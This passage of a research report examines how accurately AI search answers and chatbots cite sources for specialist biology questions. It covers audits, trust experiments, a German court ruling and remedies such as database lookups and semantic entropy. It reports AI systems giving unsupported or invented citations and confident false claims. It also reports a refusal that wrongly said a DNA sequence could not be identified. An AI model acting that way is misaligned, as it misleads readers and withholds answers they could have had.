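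Comparing claims with full pages shows whether someone who read the whole page could confirm the answer, while comparing them with fragments shows whether the passage that Google points to is enough. It is unclear which text Gemini had when it wrote the answer. Oumi assumed that Gemini received the fragments, titles and web addresses, but acknowledges that Gemini may have used other parts of the pages, or sources that Google doesn't show.

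The harder questions probably raised Oumi's figure as well, since fewer pages answer them directly. The effect of the different judges is less clear. Xu and colleagues count vague support as support, while HallOumi++ labels some claims separately as inferred, embellished or common knowledge, and Oumi does not explain which of these count as supported.

Nobody seems to have applied both methods to the same overviews, which would be necessary to find out how much each difference matters. Until someone does, neither figure can serve as the general failure rate of AI Overviews.

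### Chatbots and research agents

Chatbots with web search have similar problems. A 2025 study in *Nature Communications* introduced SourceCheckup, which automatically checks whether the sources that chatbots cite support their medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the study found that answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model could retrieve documents. *When fluency outpaces provenance* also separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose.

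Researchers can easily check on a large scale whether cited pages exist, but not whether they support the answer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) tested more than 220,000 web addresses cited by AI systems and found that 5% to 18% did not work. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no record of 3% to 13% of the addresses, so the models had probably invented them. This method would also count a real page as invented if the archive had never saved it, which could affect little-visited scientific websites. When models could use a tool that checks links, the share of broken links fell below 1%, but a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

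*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also examined whether sources support the answers. In August 2025, the study put 303 questions to nine public systems, including deep research agents, which search many pages and write a long report. Of the questions, 168 were on matters of public debate, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology, medicine and human-computer interaction. The table gives some of the results. "Unsupported" is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources support, and citation accuracy is much the same as citation precision.

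| System | Unsupported | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The figures differ widely, especially between two modes of GPT-5, but the highest ones are doubtful. An average Perplexity report had about six citations and about 30 statements, of which about seven counted as relevant. If 58% of the citations were accurate, the average report had three or four accurate ones, yet almost none of its relevant statements had any support. This is possible only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

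The judge, GPT-5, was also less reliable than the one Xu and colleagues used. On 100 checks of whether a source supported a statement, its verdicts correlated with those of human annotators at only 0.62. The ranking of the systems may therefore be more reliable than the exact percentages, and the systems have probably all changed since.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models and found that their factual accuracy fell as they searched more deeply, while superficial measures of citation quality hardly changed. A report can therefore cite more working links on the right topic and still be less accurate.

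### Niche questions with web search

*HalluHard*, from February 2026, comes closest to testing current chatbots on specialist knowledge. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the rest came from papers with more than 1,000. Another model generated two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the chatbots had to cite a source for every factual claim.

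The judge, a version of GPT-5 mini, opened the cited sources, including PDF files, and checked whether each source existed as described and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination, even if it was true. Measured against the labels of two human annotators on more than 120 claims, the judge was right about whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

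Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate was 30.2% with web search and 60.0% without it, while GPT-5.2's was 38.2% with it and 53.8% without. These averages include programming, where the judge graded whole responses instead of single claims. In the three subjects where it graded single claims, the averages with web search are about 31% for Claude and 46% for GPT-5.2.

The results for research questions show what web search improved.

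| Model | Web search | Source wrong or nonexistent | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | Off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | On | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Web search removed most of the false references, but answers still misreported the content of many real ones. In one case, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time. Anyone who checked only the title would have missed the error.

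Fan and colleagues suggest that a paper's title appears in many places online, while its details often appear only in the full text. The models also could not open PDF files from the links they found. This could be a serious problem in taxonomy, where many species descriptions are in old journals that libraries have scanned as PDFs.

In a separate experiment with short questions and no citations, models guessed more often about little-known artworks and papers than about invented ones. Fan and colleagues think real but obscure subjects appear in the training text just enough to encourage a guess. That would fit the earlier finding that good models reject most invented bacteria but still get facts about real subjects wrong.

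Both models in the table are about a year old. Among the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that Fan and colleagues tested, the more capable ones hallucinated less, so today's newest models would probably do better. Scores for those newest models on this test do not seem to be available.

### Specialist biology

None of these audits samples specialist questions about biology, and there does not seem to be a published one that does. The nearest material is thin:

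- Xu and colleagues had 622 overviews in their science category. However, the Artemis II mission to the Moon launched during their study and caused one of its three busiest days, so the category may contain a lot of news about spaceflight. Their category for pets and animals had 45 queries and produced only six overviews.
- Liu and colleagues took some questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, including one on why polar bears and grizzly bears count as separate species. They did not report results for biology.
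- Grossman and colleagues used the same forum, with questions such as what determines whether a phosphorylated protein is "on or off". An overview appeared for 94.6% of the forum questions, but the study did not check whether the cited pages supported the answers.
- *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* includes questions from 32 academic fields, but tests only whether the links exist.

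Xu and colleagues warn that trending queries may not represent searches about rarer subjects, so their 91.8% figure for science may not apply to a search about a little-known moth. Someone who asks Google a question about such a moth is also likely to see an overview, since Google showed one for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions.

The failure rate for obscure species is probably above 11%, because fewer pages could support an answer. It may be closer to the 30% to 53% of claims that failed on research questions in *HalluHard*. But that range comes from older chatbots that had to cite a source for every claim, whereas AI Overviews are shorter and draw on pages that Google has already found.

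## How the results page hides errors or exposes them

The audits compared answers with the pages they cite, but few readers do this. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzed a month of browsing by a representative panel of 900 people in the US, who clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews. In July 2025 the Pew Research Center reported, probably from the same panel, that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears.

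At that rate, if 1,000 people saw an overview that gave a moth the wrong range, about ten would open a cited page, and some of them would probably pick a page that doesn't mention the range. Whether anyone else notices the error depends on what the results page shows.

### One answer above the links

Browsing data alone can't show that overviews reduce clicks, because people who want a quick fact may be both more likely to get an overview and less likely to click. Agarwal and Sen (2026) therefore ran a randomized experiment, described in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the US, who installed a Chrome extension for two weeks. For 396 people, Google looked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

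The table covers searches for which Google produced an overview, about 42% of the total.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |

Overviews reduced clicks by about 38%, or 39.8% in the paper's revised version, which PPC Land dates to June 2026. In searches without an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

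Nearly all of the loss in clicks came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. In those searches, people averaged 0.32 clicks per search with the overview and 0.60 without it. When the overview was lower down, the averages were 0.68 and 0.69. Moving overviews below the first few links might preserve most clicks. But Google chose the positions, so the two groups of searches may have differed in other ways.

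The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. Without an overview, someone might have opened a specialist's page about the moth and learned its real range in passing. But Agarwal and Sen measured clicks, not what people believed afterward, so the experiment can't show how many errors went unnoticed. A reader may also spot a conflict without clicking if the extract under an ordinary link contradicts the overview.

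Links inside the overviews did little to make up for the loss. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that these links drew about 8% of all clicks, which is about three clicks per 100 searches if they mean 8% of the clicks on pages with an overview.

### What links do to trust

Most readers see the links without opening them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 people in the US to test how this affects trust. Participants read answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines, and rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The text came from real AI Overviews. One group saw it as ordinary search results, one as a plain AI answer, and four as an AI answer with an added feature. The table compares those four groups with the plain-answer group.

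| Added feature | Trust | Clicks | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to references | Higher | More | More |
| Highlighting of uncertain text | Lower | Fewer | Less |
| Share of users who found the answer helpful | Higher for large shares, lower for small ones | Fewer | No clear change |
| Google's explanation of how AI search works | No change on average | Fewer | No clear change |

The links raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The helpfulness ratings also affected trust, although Li and Aral had generated them at random. Neither feature reliably showed readers whether the answer was true.

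Links produced a significant increase in trust for only three of the nine questions. The questions on vaccines and climate change, the two closest to biology, were not among them. The experiment measured how much people trusted the answers, but did not test whether they could tell true answers from false ones.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that the relevance of a citation can affect how much people trust an answer. In the study, 303 people each asked ten questions, which ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to pages that a Google search had matched to the answer, and others got citations to random pages from other people's questions. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 10.

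Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as a check. When people had checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

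The two studies probably differ because their bad links looked different. An address taken from someone else's question is often plainly off topic, while an invented address can look right. A real page about the right moth that doesn't mention its range is even harder to catch, because the reader has to open the page and read it. When models had web search, this was the most common kind of failure Fan and colleagues found.

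Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, so the finding doesn't show that checking exposed errors.

### Links to a sentence or a passage

The position of the links determines how much work it takes to check an answer. Suppose an overview of typical length has 13 claims and eight references. If all the links are grouped at the end, a reader who wants to check everything may have to compare every claim with every reference, which makes 104 comparisons. With one link after each claim, the reader makes only 13, but this helps only if each link is next to the right claim, and often it isn't.

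A link to the exact passage saves more time, and the reader can see at once if the highlighted sentence doesn't contain the claim. But it can also hide a qualification, as when a link to "the caterpillars feed on oak leaves" skips an earlier heading indicating that the caterpillars were in captivity. Nobody seems to have run a randomized experiment on whether readers catch more errors with links to sentences or passages than with a group of links at the end of the answer.

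### Confident prose and marks of uncertainty

An overview can state a guess about a moth's range in the same tone as the fact that its wings have scales. A search engine could mark which claims are less certain, and some evidence suggests that this helps. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, had people research products with an AI search tool. On one task, the tool was likely to give wrong measurements. One group saw the model's low-confidence measurements in red, another also saw high-confidence ones in green, and a third saw no colors. The colors helped people notice wrong measurements and make more accurate decisions.

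In Li and Aral's experiment, by contrast, highlighting lowered trust even when it marked high-confidence text in green. Trust fell further when only the uncertain text was colored. People also clicked less and spent less time on the answer, so they seem to have discounted it without checking it.

The results are compatible, because the product task had a right answer and the red numbers gave people a reason to look again. The colors also worked there because the model tended to have low confidence when it was wrong, which isn't always the case. Cheang and colleagues found that errors from strong associations with a name look much like real knowledge inside the model. Those errors might therefore appear in green.

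Detailed prose can make readers more likely to accept an error. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a think-aloud study of people using an AI system, then a controlled experiment. People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. For the same reason, readers may find the claim that a moth lives in Mexico more convincing when an overview adds which trees it visits there.

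Sources and visible inconsistencies, by contrast, reduced people's reliance on wrong answers in that experiment. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend providing accurate, relevant sources and highlighting inconsistencies, though they advise testing any such design with users first. So links can improve judgment when they lead to good pages and people use them. Otherwise, they can raise trust in a false answer as much as in a true one.

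### Disclaimers

Li and Aral showed one of their groups Google's explanation of AI search's strengths and weaknesses. It mentions hallucinations, but says that using "high quality web results" significantly reduces them. On average, the explanation didn't change trust. But even though it describes weaknesses, it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, and it made people without a college degree more willing to share the answers.

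The blunter warning on Google's help page might work better, but few people who search for a moth are likely to see it. Even a prominent warning would apply equally to every claim, so it wouldn't show readers which ones are unsupported.

The label "AI" can also make people more cautious. Li and Aral found that people trusted the same text less when it was presented as an AI answer than as ordinary search results, and were less willing to share it. The difference in trust may be weak, because it was the only result whose statistical significance changed in one of their robustness checks. The label also didn't make people better at finding errors in the text.

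### Answers that change without notice

The forum user saw Google's answer about *Hylesia nigricans* change from yes to no only because they searched repeatedly. Someone who searched once saw a single answer, with no sign that it had been different the day before. Wikipedia articles have a public version history, and scientific journals normally publish a notice when they correct a paper, but AI Overviews give readers no such record.

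When an answer changes from one day to the next, the results page doesn't show the earlier version. Kim and colleagues found that people rely less on wrong answers when those answers contain inconsistencies, and seeing conflicting answers from different days might have the same effect. If the change is a correction, people who read the earlier version won't learn of it. Anyone who wants to report an error needs a screenshot, because the answer may be gone by the time someone looks into the complaint.

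### What readers gain

AI answers also have advantages over a list of links. In the first experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people made decisions faster with AI search than with traditional search, and their decisions were often, but not always, as good. An overview can also combine a moth's range from one page with its food plant from another, and explain technical terms to a beginner. The sources it cites are often credible, even when they don't support every claim.

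An answer above the links may lead people to a wider range of reading. The Washington Post tested this on its website in October and November 2024, before it launched its AI search publicly. Of 37,561 readers who used the site's search, 10,922 saw an AI answer above the usual results that cited up to five articles, and the rest saw only the results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that AI search made readers' collective attention more diverse and also increased their consumption of shared information. But all of the articles came from one newspaper, which had edited them, whereas a web search for an obscure moth draws on whatever the web contains.

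Agarwal and Sen's results are less favorable to AI answers. After two weeks, people without overviews were just as satisfied with Google as people with them, and rated its information as equally good and equally easy to find. The survey might not detect small time savings, since people may not remember a few seconds per search. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of accuracy, because people can be satisfied with a wrong answer if they never learn it is wrong.

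For many searches, saving a few seconds may justify an occasional mistake. If someone is just curious about a moth on the porch, an error about its food plant does little harm. But if they use the overview to identify the moth for a public database, an error can mislead others.

### What a non-specialist can check

A reader who knows nothing about moths can still test whether a cited page supports an answer. This means checking that:

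- the link opens and the page names the same species, not just its genus or a relative
- the page contains the claim, with the same place, number and degree of certainty
- the sentences around it don't limit the claim to captive animals, one population or one year
- the page isn't satire, fiction or an anonymous profile without sources

Scientific names can complicate even this. In the earlier example of two invented moths, the summary says that *Lumettia fusca* is common in coffee plantations. A reader who searches the second abstract for "Lumettia fusca" finds nothing, because the abstract shortens the name to "L. fusca". A search for "fusca" finds the sentence saying that there were none in any plantation.

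Non-specialists find it much harder to judge whether the page itself is right. A beginner can't tell that a photograph shows the wrong caterpillar, or that taxonomists have split the species since the page appeared. The cited pages also don't show whether other pages disagree.

At two minutes per claim, checking an overview with 13 claims would take 26 minutes, which would cancel out the time the overview saved. A German court used a similar argument against Google in 2026.

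### The German rulings

In late January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested a search for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam". The search produced an AI Overview that began with "yes". According to the overview, the publisher engaged in dubious business practices, including luring customers into unwanted subscriptions, billing them after phone calls that never took place and often changing its name. The publisher and a subsidiary, which the overviews also named, said the information was about other companies with which they had no connection.

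On May 28, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), largely granted their request for an interim injunction. It barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. As Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the false claim was ordinary but the court's theory of liability was not. German courts usually hold a search engine responsible for the content of linked pages only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the overview as Google's own statement, for several reasons:

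- The overview answered the question in its own words and with its own structure, including advice on what customers should do.
- It made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The first source was a law firm's warning about another company, which did not mention the publisher.
- Google controls the AI and could compare its output with the pages behind it.
- People can use the web without overviews, whereas they need search results to find anything.
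- If Google were liable only for obvious violations, a victim might have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages never made the false claim.

The overview probably mixed up different companies, the same kind of error as in Ashley MacIsaac's case.

Google argued that users could see that the overview came from other websites, could check it there through the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. LG München I rejected this defense because a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. LG München I added that an overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

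Disclaimers did not help either. A menu behind three dots led to further explanations, but the court found nothing in the overview itself to suggest it might be unreliable, and so no reason for users to check it. A visible warning might have weakened this finding, but it would not have answered the court's objection that the overview contained claims found on none of the linked pages.

By the time of the hearing, a later version of the overview warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that this removed the need for an injunction, but the court granted one. The publisher could prove what the earlier versions contained because it had kept copies.

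Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). It also repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, 2026). People can check the cited sources, but the browsing data suggest that they open one in about one visit in a hundred.

According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, this court and another German court took different approaches to AI answers but applied the same rule: if people understand an AI answer as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the answer. In late October 2026, Forrester likewise counted two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

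These rulings give Google a reason to prevent false claims about companies, and probably about people too. A researcher might be able to use the same argument against an overview that falsely attributes a damaging finding to them. But the Munich case depended on the publisher's right to protect its reputation, and usually nobody can claim such a right when an overview gives the wrong range for a moth.

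## Databases, claim checks and refusals as remedies

The Munich court pointed out that Google can compare an overview with its source pages. A system can also look facts up in a scientific database before it writes, generate several answers and check whether they agree, or decline to answer. Researchers have tested database lookups most thoroughly on questions about genes, where official records provide the correct answers.

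### Gene questions with and without the web

In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested ten configurations of language models on 1,600 questions they had written, 100 for each of 16 tasks. They collected three answers to each question from each configuration and graded all 48,000 by hand.

One task was to convert an Ensembl code into the gene's symbol, the reverse of the task on which the chatbots Forero tested scored 5%. GPT-4o gave wrong answers in 99% of cases without web access and right answers in 99% with it. Web access also greatly reduced its errors in matching aliases to official gene symbols and in identifying which chromosome carries a gene. The versions with and without web access ran through different interfaces, so they may not have been exactly the same model, but that could hardly explain such a large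 change.

Web access made almost no difference on two tasks about SNPs, places where a single letter of DNA varies between people. Given a SNP's ID number, the model had to name the SNP's chromosome or associated gene. Shang and colleagues suggest that gene names and codes appear on many web pages, while many SNPs are rare variants that few pages mention or that are not publicly available online.

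These failures probably occur because search engines don't index the relevant database records, which is how *GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains similar failures by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Lack of public data can't be the main cause, because the correct answers came from the public website of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), and a system that queried NCBI's databases directly got every SNP question right. Search engines may also miss the localities of many museum specimens, which are in databases but not in any article.

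### How a model queries a database

GeneGPT gives a language model a prompt with a few examples of questions and the web addresses that retrieve their answers from NCBI. To find the official symbol for a gene's alias, it works like this:

1. The model writes a web address that searches NCBI's gene database for the alias, followed by an arrow symbol.
2. When the arrow appears, a program pauses the model, opens the address and adds the result to the text. The result is a list of ID numbers for matching records.
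3. The model writes a second address, which requests the records with those numbers.
4. The program adds the records, and the model reads the official symbol from them.

For a piece of DNA, the model uses BLAST, an NCBI tool that finds the most similar sequences in a database. The model submits the DNA in one request and collects the results in a second.

On nine tasks from an earlier, smaller version of GeneTuring, GeneGPT averaged 0.83 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for the Bing chatbot and 0.12 for ChatGPT. Bing did better than GeneGPT only at naming the genes related to a disease, which many ordinary web pages cover.

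Shang and colleagues built a similar system, SeqSnap, on GPT-4o. The model first sorts the question into a category. The program then sends DNA sequences to BLAST and SNP numbers to the SNP database, and the model summarizes the results. SeqSnap identified the right chromosome for 92% of human DNA sequences and the right species for 85% of sequences from seven species. GeneGPT scored 91% and 84%. Every other model either scored close to zero or returned a message that it could not do the task.

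The GeneGPT paper reports a much lower score for human DNA, 0.44, probably because Jin and colleagues graded more strictly. They gave half a point for the right chromosome with the wrong position, whereas Shang and colleagues asked only for the chromosome. A system that got the chromosome right 88% of the time but never the position would score 0.44 under Jin and colleagues' grading.

In *Beyond GeneGPT*, Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2025) rebuilt GeneGPT with the model Qwen2.5. The rebuilt system found the right chromosome for 45 of 50 sequences, but none of its positions matched the test's answers. Those answers used one version of the human genome, and NCBI often returned positions from another. A position that is right in one version can be wrong in another, so an answer should include the genome version.

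SeqSnap also shows that access to a database does not guarantee correct answers. It scored zero on converting Ensembl codes in a comparison that Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues (2026) report in *GeneGenie*. The description of SeqSnap mentions database requests for sequences and SNPs but none for gene names, so the model probably answered the conversion questions from memory.

### Newer systems and newer models

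OpenAI has retired the models that GeneGPT used. *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Abedini, Shami and Silvello, 2026) replaced one of them with GPT-4o mini, and the score for human DNA fell from 0.42 to 0.07. The new model often wrote its requests in a format the program didn't expect. The paper's own system, GenomAgent, queries NCBI and two other databases at once and averaged 0.93 on the nine tasks.

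Using several databases helps because each one has gaps. In all 17 wrong answers about gene locations that Chen and colleagues examined, the system had used the right tools but the data it retrieved lacked the answer. Adding a general web search only partly solved the problem.

GeneGenie, published in August 2026, is the most recent of these systems. Abdelsalam and colleagues ran six models on all 1,600 GeneTuring questions, with and without databases and tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with them, at 72.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest without them, at 15.8%.

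The real gap is probably smaller, because only exact matches counted as correct and GeneGenie gave its models strict formatting rules, while the models working alone received only the question. However, two AI judges that scored answers from 0 to 10 also rated GeneGenie's answers more than four points higher on average.

Exact matching may also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 3% in GeneGenie's evaluation when asked whether a gene codes for a protein, a yes-or-no question on which random guessing would score about 50%. Abdelsalam and colleagues attribute the score to ambiguous database entries and poor prompts, but ambiguity alone should not push a score so far below chance. GeneGPT's evaluation converted "yes" and "no" into the labels in the answer key, "TRUE" and "NA". If GeneGenie's did not, it would have marked many correct answers wrong.

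The best recent evidence on models without databases is *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026), which tested 27 of them on a sample from more than 540,000 questions about human genes. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 61.9 out of 100. The models did much worse on genes with provisional names, which few papers mention, than on well-studied genes.

Training on medical text did not make up for this. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, averaged 44.9 on the seven tasks that both models have scores for, while the ordinary Gemma 3 averaged 47.7.

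Giving models abstracts did not reliably help either. When Huang and colleagues asked for a gene's functions in standard Gene Ontology terms, models given abstracts named fewer correct terms and more unsupported ones. They also wrote longer summaries that matched the official ones less closely. Some of the extra details came from the abstracts and may well have been true, so the lower scores don't all represent errors. Still, a model has to work out the required term from an abstract, whereas a database record states it.

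Nobody seems to have published GeneTuring results for the newest models, with or without database access. These models have probably learned more facts and become more reliable at writing database requests, but they would still have to look up a code or rare variant they had not learned.

### Matching the name first

A lookup can also fail because it starts from the wrong name. Name resolution means matching a name to an authority before searching or writing. GBIF covers most groups of organisms, LPSN lists the names of bacteria and archaea, and NCBI has databases of both species and genes. *Treemendous*, which describes software for tree names, divides the process into standardizing the name's format, matching it against a list, and replacing an outdated name with the accepted one.

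GBIF reports one of several match types, and each can mislead a system that treats any match as a success.

| Match type | Meaning | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The name is on the list | It may be outdated. *Lalage newtoni*, a bird, is an exact match, but GBIF lists it as a synonym of *Coracina newtoni*. |
| Fuzzy | A similar name is on the list | It may belong to another species, as with *Myrcia grandifolia* and *Myrcia grandiflora*. |
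| Higher rank | Only the genus or a broader group matches | The species may be new, missing from the list or invented. |
| None | GBIF found no single match | There may be several equal matches, as one user found with Apidae, the family of honeybees. |

The bird example comes from software documentation on JuliaHub. The plant example comes from *Ten rules for robust taxonomy in ecological datasets*, which recommends checking the results by hand. The bee example comes from the forum thread *GBIF API*.

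Name resolution would catch many of the invented bacteria that fooled models in Münch and colleagues' test. *Solispira lumina* should match nothing, and *Mycobacterium ferrum* should match only its genus. A system could refuse to state facts about a species when only the genus matches. However, GBIF's *New names* says that newly described species also match only at a higher rank, so this rule would block answers about some real species.

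A search is more complete if the system uses all of a species' synonyms. A search for *Brucella cytisi*, for example, should also include *Ochrobactrum cytisi*. But when taxonomists have split a species, the old name may refer to any of several current ones. Rayeed and colleagues counted 75,315 names in GBIF's taxonomy that lead to two or more accepted names. A program that stores only one accepted name for each will sometimes attach an old record to the wrong species. The specimen's collection site may help the program choose.

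The accepted name also depends on which taxonomic list is used. GBIF's matching tool now defaults to an extended version of the Catalogue of Life, but users can choose GBIF's older list instead, according to rOpenSci's *taxonomic names*. A system that reports an accepted name should therefore record which list it used.

Gene names cause similar problems. TFA is the official symbol of one gene and an alias of another. When Chen and colleagues asked for the official symbol of the gene with the alias TFA, NCBI ranked the gene officially called TFA first, and the model chose it. A language model that makes this mistake would then have accurate information about the wrong gene.

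### Checking each claim against its source

Even when a model has the right species name, it can still add a false range or diet. A claim checker splits the draft answer into atomic claims, replacing words such as "it" with the species name. It then compares each claim with the retrieved text, much as Xu and colleagues did in their audit of AI Overviews, and the system can delete or rewrite any unsupported claim before the reader sees the answer.

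Suppose draft answers fail as often as the overviews in that audit, so 110 of every 1,000 claims lack support. Suppose also that the checker is right 88% of the time about both supported and unsupported claims, which is about the overall accuracy that Fan and colleagues measured for their judge. It would remove 97 of the 110 unsupported claims, but also 107 of the 890 supported ones, or about one in eight. The share of unsupported claims would fall from 11% to less than 2%. A second, more careful check of the 204 removed claims could restore some of the supported ones.

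The checker tests only for support, so it would approve the April Fools' claim about microscopic bees. It can also approve a claim about the wrong species if two species share a name. Because it examines only what the draft says, it may miss what the draft leaves out, such as the source's statement that a diet applies only to captive caterpillars. To catch such omissions, it would also need to search the source for conditions on each claim.

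### Measuring disagreement between answers

When no page supplies the answer, a system can check whether the model's answer is a guess by asking for it several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France.
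3. The system calculates the entropy of the groups, which is high when the answers spread over many meanings.

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group, and

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model says five times that a moth's caterpillars eat oak, three times willow and twice guava. The entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

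Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of zero, and ten answers naming different plants would give ln 10, or about 2.30. The full version also weights the answers by the probability the model gave each one, but Farquhar and colleagues found the two versions performed about equally well.

One example concerns STARD10, a protein that transports fats. A Llama 2 model gave different answers about what the protein regulates: a growth pathway, the cell's skeleton, the exchange of DNA during the formation of eggs and sperm, and the breakdown of fats. Any one of these could look plausible, but together they show that the model was guessing.

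Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 at telling wrong answers from right ones, where chance is 0.5. A measure based on wording instead of meaning scored 0.69. *BEACON* (2026) reports only 0.60 for semantic entropy on the paper's own benchmark, so the measure's value depends heavily on the test. A detector that combines semantic entropy with 30 other measures scored 0.82 on that benchmark.

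Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but few other biographies online, which makes them a little like obscure species. A program split the biographies into 150 claims, turned each claim back into questions and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. Using this method in a search engine would take a lot of computation, since an overview with 13 claims would need 78 extra answers at two questions per claim.

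The method can raise false alarms when answers differ only in how detailed they are. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the model sometimes gave a full launch date and sometimes only the year. The same problem could arise with a species' range if the model sometimes answered "Brazil" and sometimes "southern Brazil".

A more serious weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts. Semantic entropy scored 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since answers that all agree have an entropy of zero.

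Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, semantic entropy may therefore catch a smaller share of their mistakes. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model gave the same answer in all ten attempts for about 12% of its hallucinations.

Asking a second model can help detect errors. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues also improved detection by combining signals from inside both models. However, they used trivia and school science questions. Two models that both associate *Brucella* with dangerous pathogens might make the same mistake about *Brucella cytisi*.

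False pages can defeat this method too. Farquhar and colleagues tested models without source texts, but a search engine might give the model the same extract all ten times. If that extract contains the wrong range, all ten answers may repeat it.

### What refusing costs

A system that finds no match, no support or no agreement can decline to answer, which prevents false claims but can also withhold true ones. In Jackson and colleagues' 2025 results, the more cautious Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many false answers as GPT-5, but fewer than half as many correct ones. When Haiku answered, it was right about 42% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5. Haiku also had less knowledge, so these figures don't show how more caution would change GPT-5's results.

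GeneTuring's overall score subtracts a point for an entirely wrong answer and gives zero when a model responds that it can't answer. Models often gave this response when they had to match DNA to a species or chromosome. They rarely gave it when converting gene names, where they made many errors, so they didn't reliably decline when they lacked the answer.

A refusal can itself contain a false claim. When Shang and colleagues gave Gemini Advanced a DNA sequence, it replied that determining the exact organism "from this short DNA sequence alone is not possible". But SeqSnap identified the species for 85% of the sequences in that task. Gemini lacked a tool for identifying the species, but its answer implied that the sequence could not be identified at all. A student might have believed this and stopped looking.

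A system can refuse more helpfully by stating what it checked and what it failed to find. "GBIF lists this moth, but the retrieved pages name no food plant" is more useful than "I don't know", and it doesn't suggest that the food plant is unknown to science. The system can also leave out the doubtful claim and keep the rest of the answer. Refusing reduces a search engine's usefulness less than a chatbot's, because the ordinary links remain on the page.

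### Checking one claim by hand

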